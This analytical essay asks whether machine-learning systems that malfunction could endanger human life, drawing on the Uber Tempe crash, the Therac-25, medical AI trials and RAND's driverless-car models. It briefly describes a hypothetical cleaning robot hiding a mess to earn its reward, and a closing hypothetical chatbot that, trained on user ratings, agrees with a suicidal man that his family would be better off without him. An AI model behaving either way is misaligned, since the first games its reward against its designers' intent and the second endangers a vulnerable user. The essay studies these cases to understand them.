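# Whether AI systems that fail to work as intended could seriously endanger human life

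## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers extract patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Products that rely on it now drive cars, read medical scans and help run power grids, and some of them can injure or kill people when they fail. The concern here is accidents, in which nobody intends harm, such as a car hitting someone its software did not recognise or a diagnostic program missing a tumour. The argument that such products could seriously endanger human life borrows most of its vocabulary from engineers, who were managing dangerous machines long before machine learning.

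### What a learned system is

Suppose a company wants software that spots pedestrians in camera pictures. Conventionally, programmers would write rules to meet a written description of what the component must do, but nobody knows how to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. So engineers collect many pictures, label the ones that show pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a formula (millions or billions of them in a modern neural network) until the formula's outputs match the labels about as closely as they can. The fitted formula is the model. The product around it, including its sensors, brakes and hand-written code, is the machine-learning system, or learned system for short. Other systems learn by trial and error, with a numerical reward in place of labels.

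This process leaves no written description of what the component should do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, says that the specification of a learned component is simply its set of training examples. An inspector can check code against a sentence such as "brake for any person in the lane", but it is hard to tell from a hundred thousand photographs what a model will do with, say, a person on crutches. Even a model that agrees well with the labels on those photographs may do badly on new ones, because the mathematical guarantees that would cover new pictures rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Aircraft designers can use control theory to validate a design and show that its chance of failure is extremely low, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an overview from CSET, a Georgetown University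 research centre, notes that machine learning has nothing comparable.

### Harm, risk and safety

The committee adapted its definitions from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment; death and injury matter most here. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vision component that misses people in dark clothing. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A fault that kills one person every million hours of use and a fault that kills a hundred people at once every hundred million hours both kill an average of one person per million hours. But the definition doesn't require multiplying probability by severity, so a society may reasonably fear the second fault more.

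Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Safety is freedom from risk above that level, so a safe product can still kill someone. According to the guide, people often misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, but some risk always remains after the designers have done what they can.

The tolerable level of risk varies widely. The Wright brothers accepted dangers in the air that no airline passenger would accept today, and the National Academies committee expects the tolerable risk for the same aircraft to differ between commercial and military service. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) compares road traffic, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, with commercial aircraft, which kill tens, a gap too wide for a single level of acceptable danger to cover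 both. At the 2022 accident rate for jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal crash. For a task that people already do, the obvious standard of comparison is the human benchmark, the rate at which people doing the same task in the same conditions cause or suffer the same harm. The definitions also allow a stricter standard, since the public may want a machine to do better than a tired driver.

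### The six premises

The argument has no single author, and plenty of people accept parts of it and doubt others. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. People are giving learned systems tasks in which errors injure or kill.
2. Done well, these tasks save lives, so there is strong reason to deploy the systems, that is, to use them on real people in real conditions.
3. Learned systems fail in ways their makers cannot fully specify or foresee.
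4. Testing before release cannot show that deadly failures are rare enough.
5. Deployed systems have in fact failed with harm to people.
6. Known safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it.

The conclusion is that the risk to life is serious enough to call for sustained engineering work. This does not imply that deployment should stop.

Hardly anyone disputes that learned systems now do dangerous work. The claim that they save lives serves two purposes in the argument. It explains why deployment will continue, and so why more people will be exposed to failures. It also keeps the argument from concluding that these systems should be banned, because withdrawing a system that kills fewer people than the drivers or clinicians it replaces would lead to more deaths.

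The argument depends mostly on its two middle premises, about foresight and testing, and it needs both, because either foresight or testing could be enough to justify confidence in a system. Doctors prescribe drugs whose rare side effects nobody can explain, because a large trial can put a limit on how often those effects occur. Civil engineers don't test thousands of bridges, because they understand steel well enough to calculate what a bridge will bear. If both premises are right, makers of learned systems can't rely on either method. A racing drone illustrates the difficulty of foresight. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the National Academies committee notes that human champions easily outflew it when engineers altered the track slightly. On testing, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of general-purpose systems such as chatbots by 96 experts, warns that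 checks before release miss failures that appear only in real use. Anyone who thinks that makers can list the dangerous cases in advance, or that a feasible amount of testing can bound them, should reject the conclusion, since ordinary release testing would then be enough.

Premise 5 responds to the suspicion that the argument is speculative. On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency braking off because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Early commentary had wrongly blamed the vision software. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) adds that the test operator had been looking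 at a phone throughout the trip, and that federal investigators pointed to the company's "inadequate safety culture". So the premise is true of learned systems as whole products, though not always of the model inside. A single death also doesn't show how often such failures happen, which partly determines how serious the risk is.

The last premise is nearly trivial by itself, because safeguards leave some risk in a ladder too. It matters only if the remaining risk is large compared with what is tolerable. The best image-recognition model cited by the National Academies committee labels 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion, a gap of roughly thirty-million-fold. The units do not match, because ImageNet counts errors per photograph, engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of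 operation, and a car's camera films the same pedestrian many times. But the committee's point still holds that better models alone will not close the gap, so other parts of the system, such as radar that works when the camera fails, have to. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that no combination of current methods entirely eliminates failures in general-purpose systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

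### Where the argument came from

Specialists in system safety have worked on the dangers of software for decades. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, defines system safety as identifying, evaluating, eliminating and controlling hazards. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on that tradition to warn that reliability and safety are different, and that safety belongs to a whole system of machines, operators and organisations. The Uber car is a fair illustration, because its emergency braking stayed off exactly as its engineers had arranged.

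Machine learning researchers came to the subject late. Kush Varshney of IBM opened one line of work with *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), which applied a definition from the safety literature to the standard way of training models. Under that definition, safety means reducing both risk, where the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not, for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Training a model reduces its average error on a sample of past cases. Varshney argued that this addresses risk but ignores epistemic uncertainty. The sample may come from a different population than the patients the model will be used on. It may also lack rare cases, so that the model's predictions for them depend on the assumptions built into the method. And a low average error over millions of cases gives little assurance when a hospital uses the model on a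 handful of people. These problems matter little when a website is choosing which news story to show first, and Varshney separated such uses from diagnosis or prison sentencing, where a wrong prediction can do a person real harm. He also applied four strategies from older engineering fields to machine learning, including designing out hazards and making systems fail safely.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published that June, made the subject widely discussed among machine-learning researchers. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. The paper illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or cover up a mess to collect its reward for a clean office. It might throw out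 somebody's phone because asking the owners about every object is impractical. It might experiment with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or use in an office the harsh methods it learned in a factory. Amodei and colleagues left out superintelligent machines because they thought such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and invited speculation. They called small-scale accidents a very concrete threat and admitted that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. They argued from where the technology was heading and offered no record of deaths.

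Five years later, Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from CSET, to explain to policymakers how such accidents happen, what they might look like and what to do about them. Much of the brief consists of invented cases. In one, a skin-cancer app that its developer trained and tested mainly on people from northern Europe misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of patients die before anyone notices the trend. Most of these cases draw on real incidents, but they show only that a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. The real accidents the brief lists include crashes of self-driving cars, violence that social-media algorithms helped to stir up, wrongful arrests after false face matches, and a racially biased hospital algorithm that may have led to worse care. Only some of these involve bodily harm.

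Two of Arnold and Toner's observations still hold. When many cars or hospitals use the same model, they all share its flaws. Better models will not automatically replace bad ones, because old software stays in use; government computers still run COBOL, a language first deployed in 1960. Their brief asked the US government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop standards and testing, and work with other countries.

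The National Academies study considered systems that act on the physical world, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, based on knowledge as of the end of 2024. It used "safety" narrowly, to mean avoiding physical harm to people, property and the environment, and set aside fairness and privacy without dismissing them. Its task was to set a research agenda, and its main finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures that must be reconciled. Its committee accepted that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, but wrote that learned components will never be perfect and that designers must plan for this. The committee plainly wants the technology to succeed, yet its call for a new engineering discipline is close to the conclusion of the six premises.

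### Accidents, misuse and machines with aims of their own

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts dangers from AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person does, such as a hacker who turns an AI system on a power network. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without "knowing" that it will, because the world is complicated, as when software running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Some of the best-known fears about AI concern misuse or misalignment, but the six premises are about mistakes. They require only errors in places where errors kill, and they apply to crude systems as much as to highly capable ones.

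The boundary between failures and other dangers from AI is not sharp. Researchers have made vision software fail to recognize stop signs by putting a few stickers on them. Someone who did this on a real road would intend harm, but the attack would exploit a weakness in the model, and Arnold and Toner count such tricks among the ways systems fail. The cleaning robot that hides a mess may seem to have its own aims, but the fault is in the goal its designers specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both unreliable systems and loss of control as "malfunctions", a much broader category than the engineer's, which covers parts that break or depart from their specifications.

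People can be to blame for an accident. Rohin Shah pointed out, in a discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The 737 MAX used no machine learning, but Arnold and Toner cite its two crashes, which killed hundreds of people, as an example of what competitive haste can do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that talk of accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, when the cause may lie in the pressures on everyone involved. That seems right about Uber, whose engineers worked under a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Incentives therefore belong among the causes of accidents, alongside faulty models.

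Shah and colleagues left mistakes out of their plan, and their reason is the most serious challenge to the conclusion. They argue that standard safety engineering can cut the risk drastically where there is no adversary, and that it should work about as well for AI mistakes as it has for human ones. They may be right. But they were considering harm on the scale of humanity, and a learned system could kill thousands of people on the roads or in hospitals without causing harm on that scale. They also list ways to limit mistakes: more capable models, no deployment where the stakes are extreme, "shields" that verify an action is safe, and release in stages. These measures all take work, and the National Academies committee found minimal interaction between the people who build the models and the people who know how to do that work.

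## The lives such systems could save, and the cost of waiting

The second premise, that these systems save lives when done well, matters so much because many people already die in the course of tasks that learned systems are starting to take over. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, projects that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 6.7 percent fewer than the year before. The projected rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Worldwide, the World Health Organization counts about 1.2 million road deaths a year.

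Suppose, in round numbers, that 40,000 Americans died on the roads each year and that driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles. (A driverless car drives itself in the conditions its makers designed it for, with nobody at the wheel responsible for driving.) If people drove those miles, there would be about 4,000 deaths a year. Driverless cars with a death rate 10 percent lower would save about 400 lives a year, and cars with a rate 80 percent lower would save about 3,200. Cars with a rate 10 percent higher would lead to about 400 more deaths a year.

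The calculation assumes that the cars don't change how much driving there is. Cars that are 10 percent safer per mile save no lives overall if they also drive 11 percent more miles. That could happen, because driverless taxis cruise between passengers. Taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's cars, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*.

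### What medical trials have measured

The premise is easier to test in medicine, because researchers can randomly assign patients to AI-assisted care and compare the groups. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, did this with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. For half the women in MASAI, software scored each examination for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious spots. With this support, radiologists had 44 percent less reading work and found 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

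Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and it did. But the result is compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so it is still unclear whether AI support leads to fewer missed cancers.

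Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. This is the share of known cancers found at screening rather than later, so it would also rise if the software were finding extra cancers that were harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* doubts that this explains the gain, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The paper is probably right, but none of these results are about deaths, and any lives saved would take years to show up.

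In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a model that scans patients' records in two San Diego emergency departments and alerts nurses to possible sepsis. In the five months after it went live, 9.5 percent of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4 percent the researchers had expected without it, a difference of 22 lives. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the reported gain depends on a statistical forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The study had no control group from the same months, and only one of the two hospitals saw a significant fall.

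Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of such tools and found this weakness typical. Another sepsis alert, TREWS, looked even better than COMPOSER. Patients' death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed its warning within three hours. But staff may confirm warnings fastest when the illness is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could itself affect survival.

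The review's best evidence of lives saved is a randomised trial from Taiwan with 15,965 patients. A model analysed electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients died in the group whose doctors received the warnings, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That is roughly one death fewer for every 140 patients, with most of the reduction among those the model had marked as high-risk. A second Taiwanese trial used a similar model and found more patients with weak hearts, but deaths after 30 days were the same in both groups.

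Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have so far improved clinicians' work more than patients' health. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses one to check what clinicians write during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between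 clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance.

One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most urgent warnings and rated about 92 percent of the advice as safe. Clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial ended in July 2025 and today's models are much stronger, but they won't help patients whose clinicians ignore the advice.

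### The RAND model

The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying driverless cars is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares letting companies sell the cars to the public once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

The model's users supply the assumptions about how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, how much travel will grow, and how safe ordinary cars will be. RAND describes the output as the deaths each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in most of them early release saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting led at best to about as many deaths as early release, and at worst to over half a million more.

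RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, autonomous cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and cover 80 percent of American miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. These cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

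Most of the half million seems to come from the assumption that cars which go on sale 20 years later also take over the roads much later. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. Less seems to come from the usual argument for early release, which is that releasing the cars makes them safer because they learn from driving on real roads. In this pair of scenarios, the late cars become nearly perfect only about five years after the early ones.

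Two more assumptions matter. The cars must really be 10 percent safer on the day they go on sale, and the public must not turn against them. Kalra herself thought that the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, at the time; RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

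The choice looks somewhat different than it did in 2017. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the cars instead arrived as company-run taxis in a few cities. Streetsblog reported in 2026 that an insurers' institute had found Waymo's taxis have 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in those cities. If deaths fall anywhere near as much, the policy of releasing cars that are barely better than human drivers is less relevant to Waymo than to a rival with a worse car.

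Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur, pushed the argument further in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. Suppose a company tests a terrible car, one that kills someone every million miles, for 100 million miles, and 100 people die. Suppose also that the eventual car kills one person per 500 million miles and replaces a trillion miles of human driving a year. Then 2,000 people die each year instead of 12,500. On these numbers, the testing saves more lives than it takes if it brings the better car forward by four days.

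That result is a reason to doubt the method, which would excuse almost any recklessness that sped up development by a week. Templeton himself recommended "aggressive development with reasonable prudence" and admitted that the early deaths achieve nothing if a good self-driving car never arrives. His calculation also assumes that the bad testing speeds up development. Waymo had by then driven 10 million miles with one minor crash that was its fault, while Uber, which took more risks, had to stop its programme.

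### Other remedies, backlash and bystanders

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, accused the industry of presenting driverless cars as the only cure for road deaths. American road deaths peaked in 1972 and then fell without AI, thanks to seat belts, airbags, drink-driving laws and better roads. Bailey and Erickson favoured the Safe System approach, which means designing roads and setting speeds so that drivers' inevitable mistakes don't kill. Minnesota's road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years under this approach. They also mocked the habit of counting all 1.25 million of the world's yearly road deaths (the figure at the time) as lives driverless cars could save, since many of those people die on roads without the lane markings that the cars relied on.

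Their criticism of the sales pitch is fair, but it isn't a reason to hold the cars back, because a state can build roundabouts and license driverless taxis in the same year. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, a plan for ending American road deaths by 2050, includes both. Other remedies do reduce the harm of waiting, because if ordinary driving becomes half as deadly, so does the driving that a delayed car would have replaced. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, over six times the 400 lives calculated above.

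It's hard to say how much credit the Safe System approach deserves for that. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, credited it with the fall in early 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025), and the District of Columbia was among the places where deaths dropped by a fifth or more. A year later, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* listed the District among the places where deaths had risen by a tenth or more.

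A few early deaths could turn the public against self-driving cars and delay them for longer than caution would have. RAND's Kalra said that a backlash after one crash could bring the industry to a halt and so cause the greatest loss of life of all. After the death in Tempe, Uber shut down its testing and the US Senate was reconsidering its bill on self-driving cars, according to *Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Templeton noted, however, that Tesla's sales did not suffer when drivers died while using its Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a person's supervision. Eight years after Tempe, Waymo is carrying passengers in several cities. So far the backlash seems to have hurt particular companies more than the technology, though a crash that killed several children might have a different effect.

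The hardest objection is about who bears the risk. A drug doesn't kill people who don't take it, but a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, as happened to Elaine Herzberg while she was crossing a street in Tempe. The people saved by better cars years later will mostly be strangers to those killed by early ones, and many of us think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

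Kalra's *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017) compares driverless cars to teenage drivers, whom society allows on the road under restrictions such as learner's permits even though they put others at risk while they gain experience. The comparison has some merit, since bystanders already face risks from human drivers that they never agreed to. A car that is safer for bystanders as well as for its passengers reduces their risk from the first day. The objection that bystanders did not consent still fully applies to cars that are worse than human drivers when they are released, and to cars that are safer only for those inside.

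### Safer than which driver?

Kalra told Congress that it "seems sensible" to allow driverless cars once they are safer than the average human driver, because any stricter rule would keep people relying on worse drivers for longer. That standard has the major advantage of accounting for deaths caused by delay, which nobody blames on the regulator.

But the average driver is a strange benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra testified that 29 percent of fatal crashes involved drunk driving. Drunk drivers cover only a small share of miles, so sober drivers have fatal crashes at very roughly 70 percent of the average rate. Someone who never drives drunk would therefore take on extra risk by switching to a car that is only 10 percent safer than average. The number of lives saved depends on whom the car replaces. A driverless taxi that drove no better than a careful person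 could save many lives by taking drunk people home, but it might save none by replacing a professional driver.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on automated vehicles for decades, argues that being safer than the average human driver is necessary but not enough. He says the cars must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to a good record over the previous million miles.

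The average can hide a shift of this kind. Suppose that of the 4,000 deaths in the earlier calculation, 3,000 are people in cars and 1,000 are people on foot or on bicycles. If driverless cars cut deaths in the first group by a fifth and raised them in the second by a fifth, 600 fewer people in cars would die, and 200 more pedestrians and cyclists would. The cars would be 10 percent safer overall, so they would pass Kalra's test, but they would fail Koopman's.

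The two views conflict mainly over cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A car that is 80 percent safer will probably be safer for pedestrians too, and would still be much safer overall if it stopped at every red light. For slightly safer cars, Koopman's conditions could lead to some deaths, perhaps a few hundred a year by the calculation above. But when the margin is only 10 percent, a regulator could easily mistake a car that is worse than people for one that is better, and in 2017 RAND knew of no accepted method for telling them apart.

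## What counts as failing to work as intended

Comparing a machine with a human driver requires counting the machine's failures, and it isn't obvious what to count. The everyday test, whether a product did what its makers specified, works badly for learned components because they have no written specification. It also misses cases in which people died although every part of a machine worked as designed. It helps to separate five kinds of failure, which often occur together.

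### Five kinds of failure

A malfunction occurs when a part breaks or departs from its specification, as when a brake line leaks, a sensor fails, or a program does something other than what its design called for. ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for such faults in cars, covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour". It does not address how well a system performs when nothing has broken.

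A newer standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills that gap. It covers functional insufficiency, where nothing breaks but the design cannot handle the situation. Learned systems fit this standard much better than the older one. A model that misses a pedestrian in low sun has not broken, since it is running exactly the formula its training produced.

ISO also counts a poor specification as a functional insufficiency, but it should be treated as a separate kind of failure because the remedy is different. Better training or another sensor may fix poor performance, but will not correct a specification that asks for the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that picked out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the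 patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed this problem, which would have remained even if the model had predicted costs perfectly.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker advises against but could have predicted, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself. The newer ISO standard covers it but excludes deliberate violations of a system's intended use. The final draft's example of a violation, which ISO calls "feature abuse", is a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The exclusion sensibly limits what a carmaker must design for, but it leaves out some accidents, because the driver with the fake hand doesn't mean to hurt anyone. The maker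 can also foresee a trick like that once it is widely known.

Finally, a person and a machine can fail together even when the person is trying to do the job and the machine works as designed. An operator may misread a vague warning, or get control back with too little time to use it. The National Academies committee remarks that the usual models of the engineering process have trouble capturing this kind of breakdown. The line between breakdown and misuse is blurred, since a machine that needs help only once a month makes it easy for its supervisor to stop paying attention.

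### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how dependably something does what its specification calls for, often measured as the average time between failures, while safety is about whether it causes harm. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, explains the difference using Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that holds flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure inside may be higher and the explosion worse. Whether the thicker tank is riskier overall depends on how much rarer and how much worse the explosions become. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

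Leveson had already studied a real case of this kind that involved no machine learning. The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation, and one programmer had written its software by hand. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were installed.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, and corrected it. She made the correction during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, so one part of the program acted on the new entry while another part kept the old one. The machine then fired a beam with X-ray settings while its turntable was in the position for electrons. The screen showed a dose far below the prescription and the message "Malfunction 54", which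 the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient should have received 180 rads. Leveson and Turner put the dose at perhaps 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same thing happened to another patient, who also died.

The coding error was a malfunction, and the misleading screen led to a breakdown between person and machine. The older Therac-20 contained the same coding error, but it was safe, though unreliable, because separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, new classes of students practising on one kept tripping its fuses by editing entries in odd ways, and nobody was hurt. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware protections and relied more on software. The Therac-25 in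 Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, so its record would have looked good until then.

AECL's safety estimates were also reassuring, but its analysis left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. After an earlier overdose, the company blamed a switch, changed it, and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

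The Therac-25 accidents involved coding errors, but according to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents have involved incomplete requirements instead. Incomplete specifications therefore caused deaths long before machine learning, and the habits behind them have lasted. In her 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that where hardware backups are still used, software often controls them. Machine learning adds a component that routinely makes errors.

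### Why a model is not safe or unsafe by itself

According to the textbook chapter, neither software nor a model can be unsafe on its own. The Therac's program could burn people only because it controlled a radiation beam. Similarly, the danger from a pedestrian detector that misses one person in a hundred depends on the system it is part of, even if its error rate is the same in each. It would be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs, might be tolerable in a car with radar and an independent braking system, and would be lethal in a car where nothing else can trigger the brakes.

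Kroll and colleagues make the same point about benchmark results, including those from "safety" tests. Benchmarks test a component, and an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. The researchers think this holds even for the large models behind chatbots, which look like a single component.

It is sometimes fair to call a model itself unsafe, as a shorthand. A chatbot is often little more than a model and a text box, and people consult it in settings that nobody designed it for. If a model regularly gives dangerous medical advice, it will be dangerous in most of the places where people ask for such advice.

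### The crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe shows how hard it can be to assign an accident to one kind of failure. The main source is a 2019 report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, titled *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, approached at about 44 miles per hour.

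| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around |
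| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; emergency, one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors picked her up early, about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. By a rough calculation from Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped if it had begun to brake a little more than two seconds before impact, but at that moment the software still placed her in the next lane.

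When the software did register an emergency, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such moments because it worried that the car would brake violently at false alarms, and the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. The software also wouldn't brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

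The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say Uber switched off the emergency braking for fear of an over-sensitive car, but this seems to confuse two decisions, the pause and the shutting off of the Volvo's own system. Worry about false alarms explains the pause. Uber and Volvo said the Volvo's system was shut off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. These problems were fixable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and ran both systems together.

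The operator was there to catch what the software missed. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up one second before impact. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's decisions, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Prosecutors had already decided that the company was not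 criminally liable.

This case involved four of the five kinds of failure. There was no malfunction, since investigators found no mechanical defect and the software reported no fault. The shifting labels were a functional insufficiency, probably of a learned component. The specification was incomplete because it left out people who cross in the middle of a block. The operator's phone use, which company policy forbade, was misuse. It was also part of a breakdown between person and machine, and the board called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A tally of deaths by kind of failure would have to count this one four times or choose one kind arbitrarily.

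### Whose intention counts

Suppose a company trains a chatbot partly on its users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. A man thinking of suicide tells the chatbot that his family would be better off without him, and it agrees. How often real chatbots do this is an empirical question. It is hard to say whether this chatbot failed to work as intended, because nothing broke and it gave the kind of answer its training had rewarded.

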